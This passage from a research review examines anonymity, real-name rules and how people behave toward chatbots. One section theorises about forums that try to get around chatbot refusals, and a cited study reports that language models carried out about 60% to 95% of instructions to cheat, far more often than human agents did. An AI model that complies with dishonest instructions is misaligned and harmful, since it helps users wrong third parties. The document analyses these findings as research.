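The way they counted changes doesn't support that conclusion. They recorded a change whenever a user wrote a toxic item after a nontoxic one or the reverse, and included any user with at least two changes. Suppose someone ignores community norms and 17.6% of their comments, the rate across all comments, are toxic at random. Two successive comments would then differ about 29% of the time (2 × 0.176 × 0.824), so a run of 20 comments would produce five or six recorded changes on average.

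Almost anyone who writes enough will therefore count as changing. This may be why the figure was so much higher for commenters, who averaged about 2,500 comments each, than for posters, who averaged about 150 posts. The classifier also mislabeled roughly one item in 11 when tested, which would add false changes. Most users' changes spanned several communities, but random changes would too, because the study included only people who were active in more than one.

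A better test would compare a user's rate of toxic comments in each community with the rate among that community's other members. Even that would leave some doubt, since a person may visit a political forum when already angry and a gardening forum when calm. The study shows that toxic and harmless comments often come from the same accounts, so toxicity on Reddit doesn't come only from a separate group of toxic people. It can't show what anonymity contributed, because it didn't compare anonymous users with identified ones.

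### Can SIDE fail a test?

AURA Lab's *Social Identity Model of Deindividuation Effects (SIDE)* records the common criticism that researchers can fit the model to any result unless they measure, independently of the outcome, which identity is salient. For example, they can explain an anonymous group's behavior, whether vicious or polite, by assuming that it was the group's norm. The model's two parts make this easier, because the cognitive part can explain greater conformity among anonymous members and the strategic part can explain greater conformity among identifiable ones.

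The hospital experiments are the best reply to this criticism. Postmes and colleagues chose the norms in advance and gave opposite norms to different groups, so the prediction would have failed if the anonymous groups had ignored their norms. Spears and Postmes also point out that SIDE predicted stronger group influence on isolated, anonymous people when most theories predicted weaker influence. The criticism is stronger when someone uses SIDE to explain an event after it happened, such as a forum turning nasty, without a record of what the forum's members approved of beforehand.

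Some of the model's predictions have failed. *The effects of asynchronous computer-mediated group interaction on group processes* reports on two weeks of e-mail discussions among people in different places. The researchers varied how identifiable the members were and how strong their group identity was. Identifiable groups showed more uninhibited behavior, which counts against deindividuation theory. But the results also did not support the predictions about polarization and group cohesion, which were drawn from the same social identity approach as SIDE.

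*Group Polarization and Computer-Mediated Communication* offers a rival explanation for some of the laboratory results, attributing polarization to a loss of "social presence", roughly the sense of dealing with real people. In an experiment where participants were identified to one another, removing visual cues seemed to increase polarization, while removing only verbal cues did not. Loss of social presence could explain, without group identity, why hiding faces has the largest effect in the meta-analysis. It doesn't easily explain why isolated students in 1990 moved toward the norm when they thought of themselves as psychology students and away from it when they thought of themselves as individuals.

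Most of these experiments used students in groups that lasted about an hour. Lea and colleagues suspect that anonymity affects short-lived group identities more than lasting ones such as nationality. If they are right, the experiments may overstate anonymity's effect on someone who has belonged to a forum for five years. The same team found that video could strengthen some identities, because seeing each other reminds people who is a man and who is a woman.

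Spears and Postmes answer with studies of real groups. In one, church leaders asked members for donations either in person or by e-mail. The e-mails brought in more donations, especially when members had been reminded of their Christian identity, which shows that group identity affected what people did with their own money. But the leaders presumably knew whom they were e-mailing, so the study is better evidence about physical distance than about anonymity.

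### Three jailbreak groups

SIDE and deindividuation theory make different predictions about some jailbreak groups and the same prediction about others. Imagine three forums that remove names, pictures and other signs of who wrote what. Members of the first enjoy getting chatbots to produce absurd answers. Members of the second look for weaknesses, report them to developers and keep dangerous output private. Members of the third want output they can use to hurt people.

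| Group's norm | Deindividuation theory predicts | SIDE predicts, for members who identify with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Playful testing | Weaker restraint, with more requests becoming harmful | More jokes and more attempts to get around refusals, but no general move toward harm |
| Responsible reporting | More harmful requests and more careless sharing of dangerous output | More reporting and greater care with dangerous output |
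| Causing harm | More harmful requests | More harmful requests |

A study of the harmful forum alone couldn't distinguish between the theories. The reporting forum would be the clearest test, as long as researchers looked at what members did with the output. Careful testers may have to ask for dangerous things to check a model's safeguards, so counting harmful requests could make them look reckless.

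The playful forum is harder to judge. If its members find shocking output the funniest, their norm already favors some harmful requests, and SIDE would predict more of them. Researchers would need to establish what the group approved of before looking at its later prompts, using evidence such as its written rules, the posts its moderators deleted and the posts its members praised.

Diener's version of deindividuation theory would be harder to distinguish from SIDE, because it also holds that people respond to cues around them. Unlike Diener's theory, SIDE predicts a much larger change among committed members than among visitors who read the same threads. Under SIDE, a member can also carry the group's norms into a private conversation with a chatbot. But deindividuation depends on being absorbed in the group at the time, so its effect should fade once the member closes the forum and types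 alone.

The theories also differ on what would happen if the AI provider began identifying users. Under SIDE, members of the harmful forum would cut back on prompts that could get them banned but might still approve of them among themselves. Members of the reporting forum would have little to fear and might report weaknesses more openly to show they were responsible testers. A fall in harmful prompts alone would not favor SIDE, because fear of punishment would produce the same result.

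## How much online abuse comes from anonymity, and do real names reduce it?

In the laboratory studies, anonymity had only a small average effect on rule-breaking and sometimes made people follow their group more closely. These results cast some doubt on the common view that anonymity is to blame for online abuse and that requiring real names would reduce it. But the laboratory groups were short-lived and had little at stake, while people on websites have real grudges and reputations. Some sites have changed their rules on names for all users at once, and South Korea imposed such a change by law between 2007 and 2012.

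Most of this evidence concerns insults and threats aimed at other people, not prompts to an AI system. It is still useful because it shows how people's behavior changes when a company or their peers can identify them.

### Six reasons people may loosen up online

*The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) is the best-known version of the popular explanation. Suler, a psychologist at Rider University, divided online disinhibition into two kinds. Benign disinhibition includes confiding a secret fear or making an unusual effort to help a stranger. Toxic disinhibition includes insults and threats, but also more private behavior, such as visiting the kinds of violent or criminal places online that a person would never explore offline. Suler admits that the distinction can be hard to draw. Hostile words may be a breakthrough for someone in therapy, and behavior that one online group considers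 antisocial may be normal in another.

He proposed six causes.

| Factor | How it may loosen restraint |
|---|---|
| Dissociative anonymity | People can keep their online behavior separate from the rest of their lives, and may tell themselves that it isn't really them. |
| Invisibility | Nobody sees a frown or hears a sigh, even if everyone knows everyone's name. |
| Asynchronicity | Replies come later, so a person can post something hostile and leave before anyone reacts. |
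| Solipsistic introjection | Readers imagine a voice and a face for the other person, and the exchange starts to feel like talking to themselves. |
| Dissociative imagination | Online life feels like a game whose rules stop applying when the computer is off. |
| Minimization of authority | Without the clothes, offices and body language that signal status, powerful people seem like equals. |

Only the first factor on the list is anonymity in the ordinary sense, so a real-name rule would not affect most of the others. Two old friends arguing by text message know who they are talking to, but they can't see each other's reactions. Some of the factors also depend on there being a person at the other end, which is not the case with a chatbot.

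Suler's paper is an essay based on clinical ideas and everyday observation, and it doesn't measure how much each of its six factors contributes. He thought the factors usually reinforce each other, though one or two might account for most of the effect in some people. This is plausible but hard to disprove, because almost any abusive message online involves several of them.

Suler also argued against treating a person's disinhibited self as the "true" one. In his view, a man who is mild at dinner and vicious in a comment thread has two sides that appear in different settings. If so, people who write abusive comments aren't simply abusive people who have gone online. But Suler expected some people to change barely and others dramatically, so a few susceptible people could still produce much of the abuse.

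### Anonymity or hidden eyes?

Online, anonymity usually comes with invisibility and a lack of eye contact. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) varied the three separately in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*. They recruited 142 students, half of them women, from two Israeli institutions and paired strangers at random. Each pair had to discuss a dilemma by online chat and agree on a solution.

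The two students sat in different rooms. According to Scientific American, some pairs exchanged identifying details, some could see each other from the side through webcams, and some had to keep almost constant eye contact through close-up cameras on top of their computers. A close-up can show little besides the eyes, so students could make eye contact while remaining nameless and unrecognizable. This let the researchers test all eight combinations of the three conditions. They measured "flaming" (hostile language such as insults and threats) through the students' own reports, expert ratings of the chats and text analysis.

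Eye contact was the only factor that had a statistically significant effect by itself in Lapidot-Lefler and Barak's study, although they had expected it to have the weakest effect and anonymity the strongest. Students were about twice as likely to be hostile when they couldn't see each other's eyes, according to Scientific American. The effect of anonymity depended on whether the partners could see each other's eyes, and invisibility had no detectable effect.

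Random assignment makes this good evidence that eye contact reduces hostility, and the result is more convincing because it contradicted the researchers' prediction. It is weaker evidence that anonymity is unimportant, because the 71 pairs came to only about nine in each combination, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The anonymity was also mild. Students hid their details from a stranger but not from the researchers, and being rude about a made-up dilemma didn't put anyone's job or friendships at risk.

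The researchers concluded that earlier work had paid too much attention to anonymity and defined it too broadly. They suggested that what matters is a general sense of being unidentifiable, which revealing a name alone may not remove. Someone called Maria Silva can post under her real name and still feel unidentifiable if readers know nothing else about her.

A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that benign and toxic disinhibition have the same causes. In *The benign online disinhibition effect*, Lapidot-Lefler and Barak varied the same three factors with 144 adults. Different combinations affected how much people disclosed about themselves, but none affected how helpful they were. The experiment tested seven possible effects on each of several measures, so some of the positive results could be due to chance.

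People don't make eye contact in comment sections and forums, whether or not they use their real names. If the first experiment's result applies to these settings, a real-name rule should do little to reduce abuse.

### Do people behave better under their own names?

Simple comparisons often suggest that real names reduce abuse. The communication researcher Arthur Santana studied comments about immigration at American newspapers and found that 53.3% were uncivil at papers that allowed anonymity, compared with 28.7% at papers that required real names. But the papers may also have differed in their readers and in how strictly they moderated comments.

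*Real Name, Real Face, Real Talk?* (2025) found a similar pattern on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. The researchers sorted users by whether their profiles showed a name and a face, and used a language model to rate the toxicity of their posts. Users who showed both tended to post less toxic content. Servers with more moderation also had less toxicity. But people choose what to put on their profiles. A lawyer who uses Mastodon to meet other lawyers has reason both to show her face and to be polite, and she would probably stay polite without the photo.

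The largest study of this kind, *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016), points to the opposite conclusion. It analyzed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions posted to a German website between 2010 and 2013. Signers had to give the site a name and address but could choose to show other visitors only their postal code. About 29% of commenters hid their names.

To measure aggression, the researchers compiled a list of 1,481 words expressing insult, contempt or disgust and counted how many appeared in each comment. About one in five comments contained at least one. Commenters who showed their names used slightly more of these words than those who hid them, even on the same petition.

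The difference was tiny. A hundred comments contained about 37 aggressive words on average, and anonymous commenters used roughly two or three fewer per hundred comments than named ones, calculated from the published estimate. The gap was wider on controversial petitions, on petitions linked to a scandal, and in comments that used words about fairness, and it disappeared when none of these conditions applied.

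Rost and colleagues explain this by arguing that many aggressive commenters believe they are defending a moral standard. People who think a politician is corrupt feel they have nothing to hide, and a named accusation is more credible than an anonymous one. The opponents of racism in Douglas and McGarty's experiment were similarly harsher when their own side could identify them.

The pattern may not extend to other kinds of abuse. People on a petition page mostly agree with each other, and signing their names is part of the point. The word list also captured moral outrage that many readers wouldn't consider abuse, such as calling a deportation policy disgusting. Rost and colleagues say that their design can't establish cause and effect, since commenters chose whether to show their names. The website could also identify every commenter, so the study covers only anonymity among peers and can't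 show how people would behave if the website didn't know who they were.

### Who chooses to be anonymous?

When people choose whether to use their names, comparing named and unnamed users partly means comparing different kinds of people. According to the University of Queensland's *What drives us to be anonymous online* (2024), Lewis Nitschinsk and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people from around the world about why they sought anonymity, and used a diary to track what they did online over a week. Those who wanted to express themselves were more likely to be self-conscious and socially anxious, while those who wanted to troll or bully were more likely to have sadistic or psychopathic tendencies.

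An anonymous forum could be nastier than a real-name site even if anonymity had no effect on anyone's behavior, because it would attract more people who enjoy hurting others. It would also attract more shy people, who might make it gentler. This selection can make anonymity look more or less harmful than it is, depending on who joins. Nitschinsk suspects that anonymity also amplifies antisocial behavior by making people less accountable, so both selection and a real effect on individuals may contribute. His findings depend partly on people admitting to their own trolling, which some will have been reluctant to do.

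In some cases the abuse comes before the anonymity. The UK government commissioned Revealing Reality's *Abuse and anonymity* (2022) while preparing its Online Safety Bill. The study was based on interviews with 23 social media users, including abusers and victims of abuse, and a smaller number of experts. Some of the abusers had originally posted under their real names and hadn't wanted to be anonymous. They became anonymous only after platforms banned them. A survey conducted after the bans would find that these abusers had anonymous accounts, which could be mistaken for evidence that anonymity had made them abusive.

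Other interviewees did say they felt freer to be unpleasant when nobody knew who they were. But few of the abusers said they would stop if they lost their anonymity. Some wanted people to know who they were because shocking posts brought them attention and followers, or because they believed they were telling the truth. Twenty-three interviews can't show how common any of this is, and people are poor judges of what they would do under different rules. But the interviews do show that anonymity and abuse can be correlated because abuse leads people to be anonymous.

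Syrjämäki, Ilves and colleagues (2024) surveyed 215 English speakers for *Online disinhibition mediates the relationship between emotion regulation difficulties and uncivil communication*. People who had trouble managing their emotions reported more online disinhibition, and people who reported more disinhibition were more likely to have posted, shared, shown or liked uncivil content in the past three months. Nearly half, 104 people, had done at least one of these, though 20 of the 104 never posted anything online.

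The results fit Suler's view that people differ in how much the internet loosens their restraint. But the researchers measured everything at the same time, so they couldn't tell whether disinhibition led to incivility. People who had already been rude online might well agree with a statement such as "My behaviors online are less restricted than in person".

Ding, Lin and Chen (2025), in *Why individuals with trait anger and revenge motivation are more likely to...*, surveyed 1,574 pupils at seven schools in Fujian province, China, where social media platforms require users to register with their real identities. Pupils with angrier temperaments reported more cyberbullying if they scored high on toxic disinhibition, but temperament made no noticeable difference among those with low scores. The desire for revenge followed the same pattern.

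Ding and colleagues cite the persistence of cyberbullying in China as a sign that factors other than anonymity contribute to disinhibition. Toxic disinhibition can exist even where platforms know who their users are. The study can't show whether real-name registration reduces it, because there was no comparison group without registration. Its measure of toxic disinhibition also included statements such as "Writing insulting things online is not bullying", which bullies might agree with to excuse their behavior. The pupils reported very little bullying, averaging 1.05 on a scale where 1 meant never and 4 meant three times in the past three months.

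Abuse can also seem more common online than it is. The Asia Business Daily's *Could Anonymous Users Cause Malicious Commenters?* describes a study of about 8,000 internet users which concluded that the internet makes a hostile minority more visible rather than making people more aggressive. A man whose insults reach a handful of people over dinner may reach thousands in a comment thread.

### South Korea's real-name law

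A law avoids some of these problems because users don't choose whether it applies to them. South Korea introduced identity checks in 2005 for discussion of elections and extended them to large websites in July 2007. Lee (2012) reports in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that both main political camps supported the wider law after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments.

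Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, describe South Korea's 2007 real-name rules, which covered 37 websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000, which raised the number of sites to 153. Before someone could post, the site had to check their identity using the registration number that the state gives every resident. Online libel could bring up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, then worth about $20,000.

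The law removed provider anonymity, which meant that prosecutors could trace a commenter, but it left peer anonymity in place. Sites didn't have to display real names, and most continued to show pseudonyms. Describing the law as a ban on anonymous comments, as people often do, is therefore misleading.

South Korea's real-name system made a poor early impression. Kim (2007), in *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System*, reported that the country's two leading portals, Naver and Daum, began checking identities on July 1 as a trial. Later that month, after the Taliban kidnapped 23 Koreans in Afghanistan, users flooded the portals with posts, some calling for the hostages' execution. Abuse continued despite the checks, but a divisive national crisis would have produced a surge of angry posts under almost any rules, so we can't tell from this episode how many there would have been without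 the checks.

Cho and Kim made a more careful comparison, using about two million posts from the politics forum of a major portal, where users had pseudonyms, and a smaller set from a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions, including a vulgar nickname for the president. They compared the 60 days before and after the law, and the six months before and after, then repeated both comparisons for the same period a year earlier.

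The share of aggressive posts fell on the portal but not on the newspaper forum, as we would expect if the law mattered mainly where users had been harder to identify. Users of both sites were exposed to the same political news, so a calmer national mood is a less likely explanation. However, the newspaper forum is an imperfect comparison because its readership was smaller and different.

The overall share could have fallen through selection, with abusive users leaving and politer ones arriving. Cho and Kim therefore also followed individuals. They checked whether people who had sworn in the month before the law swore again in the month after it. They did the same for people who had sworn in July 2006, when nothing had changed, and compared the two groups in a difference-in-differences design. Some people who swear one month will be politer the next under any rules, and the earlier group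 shows roughly how many.

Swearing and slander fell substantially among people who posted often, but not among those who posted once or twice a month. Frequent posters had more to lose if a site closed their accounts, and they may have been more aware of the law. Because the same people changed, this is the best evidence that the law affected behavior rather than just the mix of users.

It is unclear what caused the change, however. According to Cho and Kim, most large Korean websites had already checked identities when people signed up, so existing members didn't have to do anything new. For many of them, the law can't have worked by revealing their identities to the company, which already knew them. It may have worked by reminding them of this, or through publicity about fines and prison sentences. If so, the effect could fade as people stopped thinking about it. The word lists also miss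 users who switched to new insults or unusual spellings.

The overall effect seems to have been small. Poynter (2012) cites a study by the Korea Communications Commission, the national regulator, which found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. Korean newspapers reported a fall from 13.9% to 13.0% of all comments, a relative drop of roughly one in fifteen. Some journalists took this as proof that real names don't work, but Poynter notes that Cho and Kim reached a more favorable conclusion after looking at two sites over a longer period. The two results are compatible because a clear change among frequent users of one forum could shrink to almost nothing in a national average. A before-and-after comparison also can't establish how much of even this small fall the law caused.

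Evidence from the law's last months was less encouraging. After the government announced in December 2011 that it would repeal the law, some sites stopped checking identities before the April 2012 general election, while others continued. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared political comments on 26 news websites during the campaign. Sites that still checked identities had no less flaming than those that had stopped, and possibly more. Flaming was less common when commenters logged in through a social media account that made their profile visible to readers, especially among people who commented a moderate amount.

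Cho and Kwon interpret this as a difference between being traceable by authorities and being visible to peers. Someone whose friends can see his comments wants to make a good impression on them, but he may not think about the record of his identity that a news company keeps. This is reasonable, but their design is weaker than the 2007 one. Each site decided whether to keep checking identities, and those with the worst commenters may have been the most reluctant to stop. Commenters also chose how to log in, and a person who planned to insult someone had good reason to avoid an account that his friends and family could see.

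Neither study covers abuse that moved elsewhere. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* notes that Facebook and Twitter were exempt from the Korean rules, so anyone who disliked the checks could use a foreign service instead.

### Stolen data and the end of the law

Checking identities left websites holding large amounts of personal information. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included resident registration numbers, which are very hard to change and which Koreans used as identification for many other purposes. Freedom House reports that the government and companies were soon discussing replacements, such as mobile phone numbers or special internet IDs. Many sites had collected the numbers before 2007, so the law wasn't the only reason the data existed,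 but it obliged them to keep verifying people.

Users and Media Today, an online news publisher that the regulator had added to its list of covered sites in 2010, complained to the Constitutional Court of Korea that the rules violated freedom of expression. On August 23, 2012, all eight judges agreed. Lee reports that they reasoned the law discouraged people from expressing dissent for fear of punishment. According to Cho and Kwon, the court also thought the law served only a limited public interest now that so much discussion had moved to mobile messaging and social networks.

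The separate rules for elections lasted longer. They required news sites to check the identity of people who posted support for, or opposition to, parties and candidates, and allowed the election commission to demand the verification records. The Constitutional Court of Korea later struck down the identity-check requirement in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*.

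The judges had to consider people who stayed silent as well as those who became politer. Cho and Kim found no link between the law and how many people took part in the forums they studied, but this doesn't rule out self-censorship, because people can keep posting while avoiding criticism that might get them prosecuted. Word counts also can't show whether a user has stopped slandering a minister or stopped criticizing him altogether. *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, which compares South Korea, China and Facebook, argues that ruling parties tend to favor real-name rules to silence critics.

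### Lasting pseudonyms at the Huffington Post

South Korea changed what websites knew about their users. The Huffington Post, an American news site, first changed what it knew about its commenters and then what readers could see. Until December 2013, commenters could easily create accounts, abandon them and create more. The site then required each commenter to verify an account through Facebook but still let them appear under a pseudonym. In June 2014 it moved its comments to Facebook's system, which displayed real names.

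Researchers compared tens of millions of comments from before, between and after these changes. They measured the comments' complexity, which is roughly how much the wording suggested reasoning rather than just asserting an opinion. Complexity rose when lasting pseudonyms replaced disposable accounts. It fell when real names replaced the pseudonyms, though it stayed above its original level.

A separate analysis of the first change covered people who commented both before and after it. Their comments improved too, so the departure of trolls can't explain the whole result. These commenters may have changed because they now had a lasting identity to protect, or because they were replying to better comments once the worst offenders had left.

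The evidence here is weaker for real names than for lasting accounts. Both findings are limited, though, because the Huffington Post changed its rules only once in each direction, and there was no similar site to compare it with. The second change also came with a new comment system, which could have attracted different people or encouraged shorter replies. And complex comments aren't necessarily civil, since a person can be thoughtful and vicious in the same paragraph.

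The result suggests a reason a pseudonym may work better than a real name. Either kind of name gives a regular commenter a reputation on the site to protect. A real name also connects his comments to his employer and relatives, which may make him bland or evasive without giving him more reason to care about the discussion. The comment company Disqus found that users gave the highest ratings to comments posted under lasting pseudonyms, though it had a business interest in hosting pseudonymous comments.

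Reddit allows a closer comparison of lasting and disposable identities, because its users seldom give their legal names in either case. Guo and Caine studied "throwaway" accounts, which people create for a brief purpose and then abandon. Posts from these accounts were more likely to break Reddit's rules than posts from ordinary pseudonymous accounts. Selection is an obvious explanation, since people who plan to post something risky will often create a throwaway to do it. People also use throwaways to ask about an illness or a failing marriage, so a rule against them would affect those posts as well as abuse.

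Reputation can also discourage abuse when a site makes users' past behavior easier to see. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* (Kim, Han and Jiang, 2023) examined a website that began showing each user's comment history to others. Malicious comments fell, but so did every other type of comment. Some users apparently chose not to comment rather than let strangers read everything they had written.

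In Revealing Reality's interviews, much of the anonymous abuse that victims described came from "burner" accounts with few followers and no history, which their owners could replace within minutes of a ban. The researchers suggested making new accounts harder to create, delaying their first posts or having platforms collect more information about their owners. Most interviewees who relied on anonymity for their safety, or to explore their sexuality, wanted to hide their identity from other users but would have accepted the platform knowing it.

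## Do people behave as if a chatbot were watching them?

No other user sees a private chat with an AI system, but the provider may know who is typing and may record every message.

The experiments on anonymity involved other people who are absent from a private chat. Zimbardo's hooded students had companions and a supposed victim, and South Korean commenters had readers. Someone alone with a chatbot has no human listener and usually no visible victim, even when the output would hurt somebody. The trick-or-treaters who came alone are a closer comparison, but still an imperfect one. They didn't know about the hidden observer, whereas a chatbot user may know about the provider's logs and not think about them.

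### Is a chatbot an audience?

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply the habits of human interaction to computers, a view called "computers are social actors". People needn't believe the machine is conscious to do this. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) explains that, on this view, swearing at an AI assistant is different from swearing at a broken-down car. If the view is right, we should expect people to keep some of the restraint in front of a chatbot that they show in front of a stranger.

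Some evidence suggests that they do. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn et al., 2025) cites research in which people gave humanlike chatbots more socially desirable and less honest answers to sensitive questions, as they might with an interviewer they wanted to impress. But it also cites health screening, where some people disclose more to a computer than to a person.

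The main objection is that users know a machine can't be hurt. Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam studied conversations with an early chatbot called Jabberwacky and found that insults and sexual comments were far more frequent and aggressive than in conversations between people. They concluded that the users knew their words were harmless. But the insults also differed from curses at a faulty tool, and the researchers suggested that people treat a talking computer as neither quite an object nor quite a human. So people may tease and humiliate a chatbot as they would a person, but without the usual restraint.

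Hill and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2015, when they compared conversations with a chatbot to online conversations between people. Users sent the chatbot more but shorter messages, with more profanity. Chatbots were mostly toys then, and some people probably visited them to be rude. *What's to bullying a bot?*, which analyzed 283 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, found more verbal aggression and sexual comments when the bot appeared more humanlike. This counts against the idea that users behave better when a bot seems human, though a user's aggression could also have influenced the bot's replies.

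Nobody outside the companies knows how common such abuse is today. Lima and Morisseau point out that providers don't release their customers' conversations, so researchers have often written the insults themselves and tested how assistants respond. Many real insults may be jokes. Insults also differ from adversarial prompting, because a person who calls a chatbot stupid isn't trying to get it to do anything.

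### Who abuses chatbots?

Pál, Zsido and Basler (2026), in *If it doesn't have a soul, it doesn't hurt?*, surveyed 289 adults in late 2024 about bullying they had committed or suffered. They also asked how often participants had threatened, insulted or teased a conversational AI, or made sexual comments to it. Six questions about this gave a score from 6 (never) to 30.

| Experience of bullying | People | Average score for abusing AI |
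|---|---|---|
| Both bullied others and suffered bullying | 25 | 14.92 |
| Mainly bullied others | 11 | 11.64 |
| Mainly suffered bullying | 29 | 6.69 |
| Neither | 224 | 7.04 |

Most people hardly abused chatbots at all. The high abuse scores came from people who also reported bullying other humans, which suggests that much of the abuse reflects tendencies users already had. Lima and Morisseau describe a similar result for robots, where people who abused them also wrote more abusive tweets.

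Pál and colleagues conclude that abuse of AI comes from a combination of aggression and vulnerability, and that a history of bullying others isn't enough on its own. Their data support this only weakly. The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance, and the second had only 11 people. In their regression, the coefficient for bullying others was close to zero, but it appears to apply to someone with a victimization score of zero, which is impossible because the scale starts at 8. At the average victimization score, the same equation implies that each extra point for bullying others is associated with about 0.27 more points for abusing AI.

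The survey was also cross-sectional, measuring everything once, so it can't show whether bullying led people to abuse chatbots, whether abusing chatbots made them harsher with people, or whether something else, such as a willingness to admit bad behavior, explains both. Most participants were female students.

### Lying to a person and lying to a machine

Experiments on cheating give firmer evidence about whether people behave as if a machine were watching them. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked people in Zurich to flip a coin ten times at home and report the results, with about two dollars for each winning flip. Nobody could check the flips, so no one risked punishment. The experiment varied how people reported their results.

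Honest reports should average 50% wins. If people report a share *c* of their losing flips as wins, and never report a win as a loss, the average becomes 50% + *c* × 50%. So the researchers could estimate *c* for a group without knowing who had lied.

| How people reported | Reported wins | Estimated share of losing flips misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 53.5% and 54.0% in two rounds | 7.6% |
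| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Automated system with a recorded human voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 62.0% and 61.3% in two rounds | 23.4% |

People cheated about three times as much on the form as on the call. Writing instead of speaking made little difference as long as a person received the message, nor did hearing a human voice matter much when no person was there. The extra cheating was mostly in reports of eight or more wins, which look suspicious. This fits the idea that people on the call worried about looking like liars.

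In a second experiment, new participants first did the task under identical conditions and then chose between the call and the form for another round. Each additional win they claimed in the first round made them about four percentage points more likely to choose the form. Likely cheaters therefore tended to choose the machine, in addition to people cheating more when they used one.

Two earlier experiments found no significant difference between reporting by telephone and by computer. Maréchal and colleagues object that these experiments changed the voice and the human presence together. But their own comparison of the call with the form also changed both, and it found a large difference. The size of the effect probably depends on the setting.

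Researchers disagree about why customers behave less ethically with an AI agent than with a human one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, think customers expect to feel less guilty about wronging a machine. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, in *No one is watching*, argue that customers feel less judged because they don't think an AI agent can judge them. In their experiments, prompting people to think about being judged didn't restore the feeling of being judged. The gap between AI and human agents was largest when misconduct was hard to detect and when being moral mattered less to a person's self-image. However, the experiments measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

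### When the machine can catch you

A provider can search its logs and close accounts, so a chatbot user faces some risk. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) added such a risk to a cheating game. The 170 participants drew a number in private and earned more for reporting a higher one. Almost everyone drew a 2. A person or a machine then checked the reports, and false ones could bring a substantial fine. Only some participants knew the rules for checking.

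| Who checked | Honest | Cheated partly | Claimed the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, known rules | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Machine, known rules | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Person, hidden rules | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Machine, hidden rules | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

When people knew the rules, it didn't matter whether a person or a machine checked their reports. When the rules were hidden and a machine did the checking, nearly half claimed the maximum. The researchers suggest that lying to a machine under unclear rules feels more like gambling than wrongdoing. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that higher reports attracted more scrutiny, so people who knew the rules had more reason to keep their lies small than people who didn't. This can't explain why machines and people produced different results, but each group had only about 40 members, and the overall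 share of people who cheated didn't differ reliably between groups.

Chatbot users are usually in the fourth situation, because they seldom know exactly what triggers a review. If the result carries over, vague monitoring would leave many people's behavior unchanged and do little to moderate the worst requests. However, this extrapolates a long way from a single report of a number.

### Asking a machine to do the cheating

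People in those experiments lied to a machine, whereas a person who prompts a chatbot for something harmful is asking the machine to act for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation closer to this. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to report for them.

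| How people gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No delegation, reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The researchers' explanation is that a dial lets people get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie, so they can keep thinking of themselves as honest. The rates were nearly the same in a second study, which let people choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction was on offer, so the vague options didn't attract more people.

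The 15% figure is close to what random choice would produce. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main results still held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of these categories, so the way they counted is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

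The results were less dramatic when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as chatbot users do. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a language model, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, much as with the explicit rules. There was no clear sign that people asked the machine to cheat more than they asked the human. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people told machines to declare 82.9% of it on average and humans 85.0%. Participants in both experiments could expect researchers to read their instructions, so instructing a machine and instructing a human may have felt more alike than a private chat and a conversation with an accomplice would.

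The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models, all now old, carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. A person who wants help with something wrong ordinarily has to find someone willing, and risks the embarrassment of being refused by someone who will remember the request. A refusal from a chatbot doesn't carry that embarrassment.

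### Whose judgment do users fear?

Many people hide their AI use, but mostly from other people. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 180 users, 112 of whom said they had kept some use secret. The 125 cases that users described included love messages to partners, work emails, and sexual roleplay that one user hid from other people but typed into a company's system.

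The researchers then gave each of 300 users one of six imaginary situations. For a general information search, 16% would have hidden their use of AI even when asked directly. The average across the other five tasks, which included schoolwork and creative writing, was 54%, with a high of 70% for personal messages. For schoolwork, only 10% had moral doubts of their own, but 70% thought others would consider it unethical or inappropriate.

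Expected judgment by others statistically accounted for about 89% of the difference in willingness to hide AI use when asked. Participants' own judgment had no significant effect. This doesn't prove that fear of judgment caused the secrecy. Participants said whether they would hide their use before answering the questions about judgment, so they may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The tasks were also mostly legitimate. Still, the result fits the coin experiment, in which people's behavior depended on whether another person would receive their answer.

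### What users know about the logs

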